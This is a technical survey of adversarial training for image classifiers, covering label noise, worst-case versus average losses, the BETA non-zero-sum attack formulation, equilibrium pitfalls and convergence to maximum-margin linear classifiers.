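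A large network can usually fit a mislabelled image, since no other image is exactly the same, but doing so makes the network less robust. If it learns to call one photograph of a cat a dog, an attacker can alter similar cat photographs until they resemble that one. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves this for data that fall into small clusters with one true class each. Suppose there are 100 clusters of equal weight and 1% of the labels are flipped at random. With about 76,000 training points, there is at least a 95% chance that every cluster contains a flipped label. Any classifier that fits all the labels can then be attacked at every point if the attacker's budget is at least as large as a cluster's diameter.

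Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, drop the assumption about clusters. They show that, for any distribution on a bounded region, fitting every noisy label leaves at least a quarter of the population open to attack once the training set is large enough. For MNIST at a budget of 0.2, they estimate that this requires more than 10^784 examples. They also prove that this bound cannot be much improved without further assumptions, because on a high-dimensional sphere some classifiers fit all the noisy labels and remain robust almost everywhere. The theorem therefore cannot explain why noisy labels do so much damage in experiments with training sets of ordinary size.

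Adversarial training failed to fit some of the wrong labels when Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted the whole training set, but an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. The adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of the random labels, since 15% of MNIST is several thousand images.

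### Rare and difficult points

Training gives up some correctly labelled images as well as mislabelled ones. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks misclassified some unusual images whose labels were correct. Ordinary networks classified these images correctly, along with similar images in the test set. A training algorithm can hardly distinguish an unusual dog from a cat mislabelled as a dog, because in both cases the label differs from those of similar images.

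A two-dimensional experiment by Sanyal and colleagues shows the trade-off that Faghri and colleagues describe. The data lay in circles of different sizes, each with a single label, and the small circles contained few points. Ordinary training classified every circle correctly but put the boundary very close to many of them. Adversarial training left more room around the large circles but misclassified some of the small ones.

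Training can give up many points. Sanyal and colleagues trained image classifiers of a standard design (ResNet-50) under ℓ2 budgets. The table gives the share of unaltered images that each network misclassified.

| ℓ2 budget in training | Errors on training images | Errors on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 4.75% |
| 0.25 | 2.77% | 7.23% |
| 1.0 | 13.97% | 18.38% |

At a budget of 1, the network gets 14% of its training images wrong even without an attack. This error rate does not isolate the effect of averaging, since the network may be too small or the training too short to protect every image at that budget.

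Fitting the remaining images might not help. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. They then removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest and ran adversarial training on the rest.

| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Robust accuracy on test images |
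|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network memorises the hard images without learning anything that helps it resist attacks on new ones. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while a network trained without them scored 0%. Adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave a robust test accuracy of 8.68%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

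These results weaken the case for protecting every training point, at least if the aim is to protect new images. They also show that averaging does not always make a network give up hard points. With enough capacity and training time, the network fitted the hard images too, but only late in training, after a scheduled cut in the size of the training steps. Its robust accuracy on test images fell at the same time.

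Adversarial training can itself create wrong labels. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that a perturbed image keeps the original's label, although the perturbation may have changed the true label probabilities. It attributes much of the fall in robust test accuracy late in training to this mismatch. If so, some worst-case losses would not be worth reducing even if all the original labels were correct.

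### Minimising the largest loss

A direct way to avoid giving up points is to minimise the largest loss in the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) study this for ordinary training in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a largest loss below 1 means the classifier makes no errors on the training set, whereas an average below 1 means only that it gets at least one point right.

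Adversarial training could minimise the largest of the worst-case losses instead of their average. In the ten-point example, this gives b = 0.5 at every positive slope and every budget up to 0.5, because the nine positive points no longer count nine times. The trainer therefore need not know the maximal budget. The same holds for any linear classifier with weights of a fixed size, because an attack lowers every margin by the same amount, so the same point has the smallest margin whatever the budget. *Thinking Inside the Ball* (2021) notes that for linear functions, minimising the largest loss is equivalent to training a hard-margin support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. In a neural network, an attack may lower some margins much more than others, so the budget matters.

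Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler argue that rare examples can deserve this attention. A face detector may learn from typical photographs that faces are round and have eyes. It needs a few unusual examples, such as a watermelon with marks that resemble eyes, to learn that a face must also have a nose or a mouth. If such examples make up 0.1% of the data, a classifier with an average error of 0.1% may get all of them wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove that a few rare examples can be enough to learn the distinction, provided the classifier fits them all.

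Their algorithm, Focused Online Learning, changes how often training uses each example. Half the time it picks an example uniformly at random, and otherwise it uses weights that grow exponentially with the losses it has recorded, so difficult examples come up more often. In a face-detection experiment, it reached zero training error after 30 passes through the data. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent still had a training error of 0.13% after 14,000 passes, because by then only about one example in 769 was still informative. The test errors were 0.14% and 0.35%, respectively.

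The experiment involved no attacks, and Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prepared the data in a way that favoured their method. They first trained a network in the ordinary way and kept only the examples it classified correctly, which guaranteed that some network could fit them all. This also removed most mislabelled examples, and sensitivity to such examples is the method's main weakness. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler acknowledge that a single outlier can make the minimiser of the largest loss meaningless. With the mislabelled eleventh point in the example above, the solution gives both labels a probability of 50% at every input, because any other classifier has a larger loss at either that point or the nine positive points beside it.

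They propose two remedies. One is to draw a much smaller random sample in the hope that it contains no outliers, but this requires the original set to have many rare examples. In their illustration, a training set of 50,000 with one outlier would shrink to 500, and about 4,600 of the original examples would have to be rare. The other remedy is to let the algorithm ignore up to K examples, which again gives up points but lets the trainer set the maximum.

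Conditional value at risk is a compromise between the average and the maximum. It averages only the worst share α of the losses. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) describes how to compute it by sorting the losses and giving equal weight to the largest. For the original ten points with ε = 0.4 and w = 1, the best thresholds are as follows.

| Share α of the losses | Best threshold b |
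|---|---|
| 100% (the average) | −1.62 |
| 50% | −0.83 |
| 30% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 10% (the maximum) | 0.50 |

Averaging the worst half still gives up the negative point. The trainer has to reduce the share to 20% before the negative point counts as much as the positive ones. In a real training set, the right share depends on how many points are rare and how many are mislabelled, and the trainer usually knows neither number.

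Other methods keep the average but give points different weights. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) relies on the idea that some points affect the position of the boundary more than others. However, the weights can make a classifier seem more robust than it is. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that existing reweighting methods fail to achieve significant robustness against stronger attacks, and proposes a weighting that it says avoids this problem.

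## The view that attacker and defender need different losses

Reweighting the training points does not change the attacker's task, which is to find the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues argue that this is the wrong task. Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss that gives an upper bound on the number of errors, so a defender can limit errors by lowering it, but an attacker who raises it may not cause any more. They conclude that such attacks are weak, that training on them produces poor defences, and that the surrogate in the saddle-point objective "voids all guarantees" on robustness.

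### High loss without an error

Their example is an image with many possible labels. Suppose there are ten, and the attacker can cause only two outputs. Output A gives the right label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Output B gives the right label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right label | 0.11 | 0.49 |
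| Highest probability of a wrong label | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Prediction | Right | Wrong |
| Cross-entropy | 2.21 | 0.71 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the classifier gives the right label. In output A that probability is very low, but the classifier is still correct because the rest is spread over nine wrong labels, none of which has a higher probability. Output B gives the right label a higher probability than A does, but it gives one wrong label a higher probability still, so the classifier makes an error. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and misses the error at B.

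The example assumes these two outputs, but Robey and colleagues also give a linear classifier with the same fault. It has two input coordinates and three labels, with scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) has scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the first label is correct. The attacker can move the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.8. Raising x₂ lowers the correct label's score, while changing x₁ raises one wrong label's score and lowers the other's by the same amount.

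Using the whole budget on x₂ gives the highest cross-entropy, 0.97, but the scores are then 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is still right. Dividing the budget equally between the coordinates gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.92. The distance to the boundary at this input is 0.71, yet an attacker who exactly maximises cross-entropy finds no error at any budget below 1.

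### One attack for each wrong label

Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise a different quantity, the margin violation, which is a wrong label's score minus the right label's score. Ties aside, a perturbation causes an error exactly when the violation is positive for at least one wrong label. The attacker therefore maximises the violation for each wrong label separately and keeps the perturbation that gives the largest one. If that largest violation is negative, no permitted perturbation causes an error.

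The defender still minimises cross-entropy, at the perturbation the attacker has found. With f(x)ⱼ for the score of label j and ℓ for cross-entropy, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^{*}),\,y_i\big),\qquad \delta_i^{*}\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y_i}\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x_i+\delta)_{y_i}\big]$$

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Here the attacker and defender have different objectives, so that no longer holds, and Robey and colleagues call the formulation non-zero-sum. Their algorithm is called Best Targeted Attack (BETA).

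1. For each wrong label, start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Move each perturbation in the direction that raises its own label's violation, project it back into the budget, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
3. Compare the final violations and keep the perturbation with the largest.
4. In training, compute the cross-entropy at that perturbation and move the weights one step downhill.

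The method needs a lot of computation because it runs a separate attack for every wrong label. With ten labels and ten attack steps, one update of the weights takes 91 gradient computations, compared with 11 for PGD training. With 1,000 labels it would take 9,991. Robey acknowledges in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), that computing a perturbation for every label and using only one could be called wasted effort. He and his colleagues also propose a smoothed version that trains on all the perturbations and gives more weight to those with larger violations.

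### How much of the guarantee survives

With two labels, changing the attacker's loss makes no difference to the exact problem. There is only one violation, and cross-entropy always increases with it, so both attackers choose the same perturbation. The choice of loss can then matter only by affecting the search for that perturbation, as in Mianjy and Arora's proof that an attack converges. The ten points on a line in the previous section have two labels, so minimising the non-zero-sum objective still gives up the negative point under the same conditions.

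With more labels, cross-entropy is ln(1 + Σ exp(vⱼ)), where vⱼ is the violation of wrong label j. Many violations just below zero can add up to a higher loss than one violation above zero, as in the ten-label example. But a network with K labels predicts the right one only if it gives that label a probability of at least 1/K, so the loss on a correct prediction is at most ln K, which is 2.30 for ten labels and 6.91 for 1,000. Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be arbitrarily large without an error, but this requires the number of labels to grow without limit.

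A misclassified input, however, has a loss of at least ln 2. With ten labels, the loss that an exact attacker finds therefore falls into one of three ranges.

| Largest cross-entropy within the budget | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Below 0.69 | No permitted perturbation causes an error |
| 0.69 to 2.30 | The attacker may miss an error that exists |
| Above 2.30 | The attacker's perturbation causes an error |

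The average worst-case loss gives a bound on robust error that requires only the top row, so the claim that surrogate losses remove all guarantees is too strong.

The objection still applies in the middle range. Counting mistakes at the points of highest cross-entropy can underestimate robust error, even with a perfect search. The bound is also looser than it needs to be. Suppose the attacker can produce either output A or an output that gives the right label 0.52 and one wrong label 0.48. The highest loss is 2.21, at output A, which is too high to rule out an error. The margin attacker chooses the other output, where the loss of 0.65 is low enough to rule one out. In general, the loss at the margin attacker's perturbation is never above the highest loss, and its average still bounds robust error.

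The remedy doesn't change the defender's loss, however. Suppose one network returns output A for every perturbation of every image and makes no errors, while another always returns output B and is always wrong. Their average losses are 2.21 and 0.71 respectively, whichever attacker we use, so each objective is lower for the network that is always wrong. As in the previous section, this holds only if the scale of the scores is limited.

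The margin attacker's guarantee also requires an exact maximum, which gradient steps may not find. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) had already proposed MultiTargeted, a method for testing a network by attacking each wrong label separately. They proved that it finds the worst perturbation when the model is linear. Each violation is then a linear function of the input, so gradient steps reach its maximum from any starting point.

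An attack that always tries to raise the wrong label with the highest current score can get stuck even on a linear model. In one example, moving a one-dimensional input to the right raises one wrong label's score, but never enough to cause an error, while moving it far enough to the left makes another wrong label score highest. A random start leads to the right half the time, so an attack with two starts fails one time in four. On a million random linear classifiers with three labels, such an attack succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where an error existed, while MultiTargeted is certain to succeed in all of them.

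No such proof exists for deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better. Robey and colleagues point out that their result holds for any classifier, unlike Gowal and colleagues' theorem. But their result concerns the exact maximum, whereas the theorem concerns what a gradient search finds.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Robey and colleagues trained a standard network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels. They compared BETA training with PGD training and with TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training. For each method they tested the version of the network that did best on held-out images during training and the version at the end of training. They attacked both with 40 steps of PGD, 10 steps of BETA, and APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best version, then the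 last.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD attack | BETA attack | APGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 / 83.21 | 45.91 / 39.45 | 43.64 / 40.21 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 / 81.42 | 47.76 / 42.92 | 44.31 / 40.97 | 43.34 / 41.33 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 / 77.20 | 48.41 / 41.55 | 44.81 / 41.22 | 45.00 / 42.90 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 / 86.67 | 43.94 / 42.56 | 42.62 / 42.61 | 41.44 / 41.02 |
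| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.22 / 45.00 | 44.54 / 44.36 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.20 / 48.70 | 46.91 / 45.90 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

The best versions differ little in their lowest accuracy under these attacks, which was 44.3% for ten-step BETA training, 43.6% for PGD training and 44.8% for MART. BETA training with 20 steps reached 45.3%, but the table has no 20-step version of the other methods, so some of that gain may come from the longer attack. Robey and colleagues report one figure per network and no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

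The last versions differ more. Between its best and last versions, the PGD-trained model lost 6.5 points of accuracy under the PGD attack, while the model trained with ten-step BETA lost 0.2. With PGD training, robust test accuracy jumped after a scheduled cut in the step size on the hundredth pass through the data and then fell, whereas with BETA training it stayed high. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong surrogate causes this decline, known as robust overfitting.

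The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the two methods differ in more than the loss. BETA runs nine attacks from nine random starts and keeps the best, whereas PGD training runs one. A fairer control would run nine cross-entropy attacks on each image and keep the one with the highest loss. Another test would be a problem with two labels, where the exact objectives coincide, so any remaining overfitting could not come from a mismatch between the attacker's loss and the error count. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) proposes instead that, after the cut in step size, the network memorises features that an attacker can easily alter.

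The results also give mixed support to the claim that cross-entropy makes attackers weak. BETA was clearly stronger on the best PGD-trained network, where it left 43.64% accuracy, compared with 46.74% for a PGD attack with the same number of steps. On the last PGD-trained network, the ten-step PGD attack, which uses cross-entropy, was slightly stronger. It left 39.90% accuracy, compared with 40.21% for BETA, and used about a ninth of the gradient computations.

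### BETA and other attacks

Robey and colleagues also compared BETA with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is the usual standard for measuring robustness, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard. BETA ran for 30 steps from a single start, and AutoAttack for 100 steps with five restarts. BETA's estimate of robust accuracy was higher than AutoAttack's on all nine, but only by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, and BETA was about five times as fast on average.

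This is good evidence for attacking one wrong label at a time. It is weaker evidence for BETA, because one component of AutoAttack, APGD-T, already takes that approach. APGD-T, run on its own for 30 steps, matched BETA's estimate on one network and gave a lower estimate on the other eight.

Gowal and colleagues had earlier found cross-entropy and margin losses about equally effective on most networks, with the margin slightly better in some cases. Their MultiTargeted attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%, compared with 45.8% under the strongest PGD attack in the original tests. On the MNIST network, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 88.36%, but ordinary PGD with carefully tuned settings lowered it further, to 88.21%.

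Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that no single loss is best for every network. They mention a practical weakness of cross-entropy, separate from the ten-label example. When a network gives the right label almost all the probability, the gradient of the loss vanishes and the attack has no direction to follow. The margin avoids this but depends on the scale of the scores. On all 25 networks they tested, switching between losses during an attack found more errors than using any single loss.

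Most of the evidence on training comes from Robey and colleagues themselves, and the 2024 thesis repeats the same CIFAR-10 results. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) reports that methods which treat attacker and defender as two nested problems generally do better than PGD training and TRADES at budgets of 8 and 16 levels. It compares other algorithms of this type, so it supports the general approach but does not replicate the results for BETA.

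### When alternating does not settle

Training can also go wrong when both players use the same loss and each always finds its best move. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier with two labels, trained on the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. The features are independent given the label, and feature i has mean μᵢ for one label and −μᵢ for the other. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε.

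Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| is at most ε, because the attacker can shift its mean to or past zero. In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, and the defender then fits new weights completely to the perturbed data.

Suppose a non-robust feature has a mean of 0.01 for the positive label, and the budget is 0.02. If its weight is positive, the attacker shifts the mean to −0.01, and the defender responds by making the weight negative. In the next round, lowering the feature would help the defender, so the attacker raises it instead and the mean becomes 0.03. The defender then makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of a non-robust feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next, although it may become zero.

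If many such features keep substantial weight, the classifier never converges. The proof applies to data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and non-robust features whose means are positive but less than half the budget. It also requires bounded variances, sufficiently many non-robust features and a sufficiently large penalty on the weights.

The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to make its mean zero, and each robust feature by the full budget. The non-robust features then carry no information about the label on average, so the defender gives them zero weight, and the attacker would gain nothing by perturbing them differently. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier.

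Neither player needs to randomise in this equilibrium. For a more general game, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist if both players may randomise.

A classifier is "robust" here if it ignores non-robust features, which is much weaker than being maximally robust. In an experiment with 2,000 features and p = 0.7, the classifier from alternating training classified every test point correctly without an attack and none correctly under attack. Balcan and colleagues then substituted the formula for the worst perturbation into the objective and minimised the result directly. The resulting classifier was 70% accurate with or without an attack, because it relied on the one robust feature.

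The direct method minimises the saddle-point objective, and Balcan and colleagues prove that its solution gives non-robust features zero weight. The problem therefore comes from alternating between attacker and defender. BETA would not fix it, since with two labels its margin attacker can choose the same perturbations.

The result has limited bearing on ordinary adversarial training, in which the defender takes one small step after each attack. Balcan and colleagues varied the number of steps when training a linear classifier to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, with a perturbation budget of 64/255. With five steps per round, the direct method reached about 80% robust accuracy by the tenth round, while alternating training reached about 20%. With one step per round, the two methods did about equally well. This is because, by Danskin's theorem, a single step after each attack follows the gradient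 of the worst-case loss. A second step per round lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by about 10 points, because the defender was fitting perturbations computed for the old weights.

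## Where training converges when every point can be protected

Averaging can cause training to leave a point unprotected only when something limits the size of the scores. If the scores are unlimited and some classifier gets every training point right under every perturbation within the budget, the lowest possible value of the objective is zero. Training that drives the objective to zero therefore ends with every point protected at that budget.

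This does not determine which of the many classifiers that get every point right will result from training, or how long training takes. For linear classifiers, both questions have fairly exact answers.

### The best linear classifier

A linear classifier has the score w·x + b. How far an attacker can move this score depends on the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause:

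$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, which is why an ℓ∞ attacker's effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. An attacker with budget ε can lower every point's margin by exactly ε‖w‖∗, so a correctly classified point is at a distance from the boundary of

$$\frac{y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}{\|w\|_*}$$

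A maximally robust classifier makes the smallest of these ratios as large as possible. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes none of the ratios, so we can choose the scale. If we set ‖w‖∗ to 1, the ratios equal the margins, and we maximise the smallest margin. If we instead set the smallest margin to 1, the smallest ratio is 1/‖w‖∗, and we minimise ‖w‖∗. The maximally robust, maximum-margin and minimum-norm classifiers are therefore the same up to scale.

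Faghri and colleagues take this equivalence from Ben-Tal and colleagues' book and prove it for any norm. The minimum-norm problem is convenient because it has no perturbation or budget, and standard convex optimisation software can solve it. The equivalence also means that any theorem about which minimum-norm solution an algorithm reaches is a theorem about robustness.

### Budgets below and above the maximum

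Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, study linear classifiers without an intercept, trained on the exponential loss. The worst perturbation has a formula here, so the saddle-point objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\big(-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)$$

When the budget ε is below the maximal budget ε*, scaling the maximally robust weights with dual norm 1 by a factor a gives every point a worst-case margin of at least a(ε* − ε). The objective is then at most e^(−a(ε* − ε)), which approaches zero as a grows. The objective never equals zero, so no finite weights minimise it. During training the weights grow without limit, and only their direction can converge.

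If ε is above ε*, every choice of weights leaves some point with a worst-case margin of −(ε − ε*)‖w‖∗ or lower. Large weights therefore produce a large loss, and Li and colleagues prove that the objective has a single finite minimiser. The same weights minimise the ordinary loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖∗, for some positive λ. Setting the gradient to zero shows that λ is ε times the average ordinary loss at the minimiser. This fixed penalty can leave some points misclassified. Neither case covers ε = ε*, where the ten points on a line had many tied minimisers.

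### Euclidean attacks

In 2018 Soudry and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent on separable data converges in direction to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin. This classifier is also the most robust to ℓ2 attacks, even though training involved no attack. Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training converges to the same direction for any fixed ℓ2 budget below that margin. The attack subtracts the same amount, ε‖w‖, from every point's margin, so the best direction among weights of a given length stays the same.

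Adversarial training does change how fast the weights converge to the best direction. Li and colleagues split the weights into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it, and show that the perpendicular part stays bounded. The error in direction is roughly the perpendicular part divided by the total length, so it shrinks only as the weights grow. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the margins rise, and the length after t steps is only about (log t)/ε*. An attack reduces the margins, which keeps the gradient larger and raises the length to about (log t)/(ε* − ε). By this estimate, a budget ε at 95% of the maximum ε* makes the weights about 20 times as long as in ordinary training after the same number of steps.

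This growth is still logarithmic for any fixed budget. To speed it up, Li and colleagues choose the budget according to the planned number of steps T, so that ε* − ε is roughly 1/√T. The length then reaches about √T, and the error in direction falls roughly as 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. The table shows what these rates imply, ignoring constants that depend on the data.

| Error in direction | Steps with tuned adversarial training | Steps with ordinary training |
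|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 485 million |

One of the ignored constants is a power of the number of training points, which counts against adversarial training. A more serious limitation is that the trainer must know ε* to within about 1/√T. If the trainer overestimates it slightly, the budget exceeds the maximum and the weights stop growing.

Li and colleagues tested the speed-up on four points in the plane, with a budget at 95% of the maximum and 25,000 steps. Adversarial training came much closer to the best direction than ordinary training, although its steps were a tenth of the size. It also lowered the ordinary loss much faster, though it did not minimise that loss directly.

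### Steps needed to reach a given distance

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, count the steps adversarial training takes until every training point is at least ε from the boundary, where ε is the training budget. This target is weaker than a margin equal to the maximal budget ε*, and training can reach it in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(ε* − ε).

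Their simplest version has a short proof. Suppose every input has a length of at most 1. Training picks a point and does nothing if its worst-case margin is positive. Otherwise it adds yx − εw/‖w‖ to the weights, which is the perturbed input multiplied by its label. Each such update raises the component of w along the best direction by at least ε* − ε, and raises the squared length of w by at most (1 + ε)². After N updates the component is at least N(ε* − ε) and the length at most √N(1 + ε). A component cannot exceed the length, so

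$$N\le\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon^*-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

With a maximal budget of 1 and a training budget of 0.9, training makes at most 361 updates, after which every point is protected at 0.9. Charles and colleagues prove a similar bound for full gradient descent on the logistic loss, and their bound also grows with the number of training points.

The paper shows how slow ordinary training can be using a single positive point at (1, 0) and starting weights (0, c). Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second weight, because the point's second coordinate is zero. The decision boundary therefore moves away from the point only as the first weight grows, which it does with the logarithm of the number of steps. With c = 1 and steps of size 1, reaching a distance of 0.99 between the point and the boundary takes about 1,100 steps, and reaching 0.999 takes about 5 billion.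 Adversarial training with a budget of 0.99 passes a distance of 0.99 after two steps, because the attack pushes along the second coordinate and the update shrinks the second weight.

Charles and colleagues' lower bound for this example is too strong. It implies that ordinary training needs about 22,000 steps to reach a distance of 0.9, whereas a direct calculation gives nine. Ordinary training is still exponentially slow near the maximum, but the number of steps is exponential in roughly 1/√(1 − ε), not 1/(1 − ε).

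They also show that the speed-up depends on taking gradient steps. If the defender instead picks an arbitrary classifier in each round that gets all the training points and all earlier perturbed points right, reaching a given distance takes, in the worst case, a number of rounds exponential in the dimension, even with only two training points. This is because each perturbed point rules out only a small range of directions, and a high-dimensional space has exponentially many poor directions to rule out.

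The experiments used artificial data with a maximal budget of 1, and two species from the Iris flower data with a maximal budget of about 1.22. At training budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, adversarial training quickly brought every point's distance from the decision boundary up to the training budget. Progress towards the maximal budget then slowed to a logarithmic rate.

### Other norms give a mixed solution

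For attacks in norms other than ℓ2, the limit itself depends on the budget. Li and colleagues prove that for ε below ε*, adversarial training by gradient descent converges to the direction that maximises

$$\frac{\min_i\, y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\|w\|_2}$$

The numerator is the smallest worst-case margin, which depends on the attacker's norm. The denominator is the Euclidean length of the weights, because training uses gradient descent. Li and colleagues call the solution a maximum mixed-norm margin classifier. It is the ordinary ℓ2 solution when the budget ε is zero, and it approaches the maximally robust classifier as ε rises to ε*. The numerator is always positive at the solution, so the classifier that training converges to protects every point up to at least the training budget, but not necessarily up to the maximal budget.

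Two points are enough to show this. Give (2, 1) the label +1 and (−2, −1) the label −1, use no intercept, and let the attacker have an ℓ∞ budget. Both margins are 2w₁ + w₂, so the distance to the boundary is

$$\frac{2w_1+w_2}{|w_1|+|w_2|}$$

With nonnegative weights, this is a weighted average of 2 and 1, so it is largest when w₂ = 0, and the maximal budget is 2. An attacker with budget ε reduces the margin to (2 − ε)w₁ + (1 − ε)w₂. For weights of a fixed Euclidean length, this reduced margin is largest in the direction (2 − ε, 1 − ε) when ε is below 1. When ε is 1 or more, the attacker can remove at least as much margin through w₂ as w₂ adds, so the best w₂ is zero.

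| Training budget | Limiting direction of the weights | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | (11, 1) | 1.92 |
| 1 or more, but below 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |

Training at a budget of 0.5 protects both points well beyond 0.5, but training longer at that budget never raises the distance from 1.75 to 2. Any budget from 1 up to 2 gives the best direction, so the trainer does not need the exact maximal budget. Above 2, the minimiser has both weights at zero, so the classifier is useless.

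A similar difference between norms appears in accuracy on new inputs. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, analyse linear classifiers on two Gaussian clouds of points, one for each label, as the number of points and the dimension grow in a fixed ratio. When there are few enough points relative to the dimension for the data to be robustly separable, ℓ2 adversarial training doesn't change accuracy on unaltered inputs, as expected if the budget doesn't affect the limiting direction. Training against ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks lowers this accuracy, so robustness can still conflict with ordinary accuracy even when every training point can be protected.

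Convergence to the mixed solution is slow. Li and colleagues prove only a logarithmic rate, and their proof for ℓ∞ attacks requires step sizes that are exponentially small in the square root of the dimension. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that any constant step size leads to the same direction. They improve the rate after t steps from 1/√(ln t) to (ln ln t)/(ln t) and give a two-point example where the error follows this formula exactly in the long run. The formula gives 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

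Large steps can make the loss fall faster in ordinary training, but in adversarial training they can keep it high. Feng and Paudice prove that for any ℓ∞ budget and any number of steps, there is a robustly separable dataset on which the worst-case loss is still above a fixed positive constant after that many steps, even though its lowest possible value is zero. The loss also rises infinitely often.

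### Choosing the optimiser or a penalty instead of an attack

The Euclidean norm in the mixed solution comes from gradient descent, and other optimisers introduce different norms. Steepest descent methods choose each step to reduce the loss as much as possible for its size, measured in a chosen norm. With the ℓ2 norm, this is gradient descent. With the ℓ∞ norm, it is sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, and with the ℓ1 norm, it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

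Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that on separable data, with the exponential loss and suitably small steps, each method converges to the largest possible margin relative to its own norm. Faghri and colleagues combine this theorem with the linear equivalence to conclude that ordinary training with each optimiser reaches a maximally robust classifier for attacks in the dual norm. Coordinate descent therefore yields a maximally robust classifier for ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent for ℓ2 attacks and sign gradient descent for ℓ1 attacks.

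The two-point example confirms this. The loss gradient always points along (2, 1), so the limits are easy to find when training starts from zero. The table gives the distance to the boundary in each norm after training without attacks.

| Optimiser | Direction of the weights | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
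| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |

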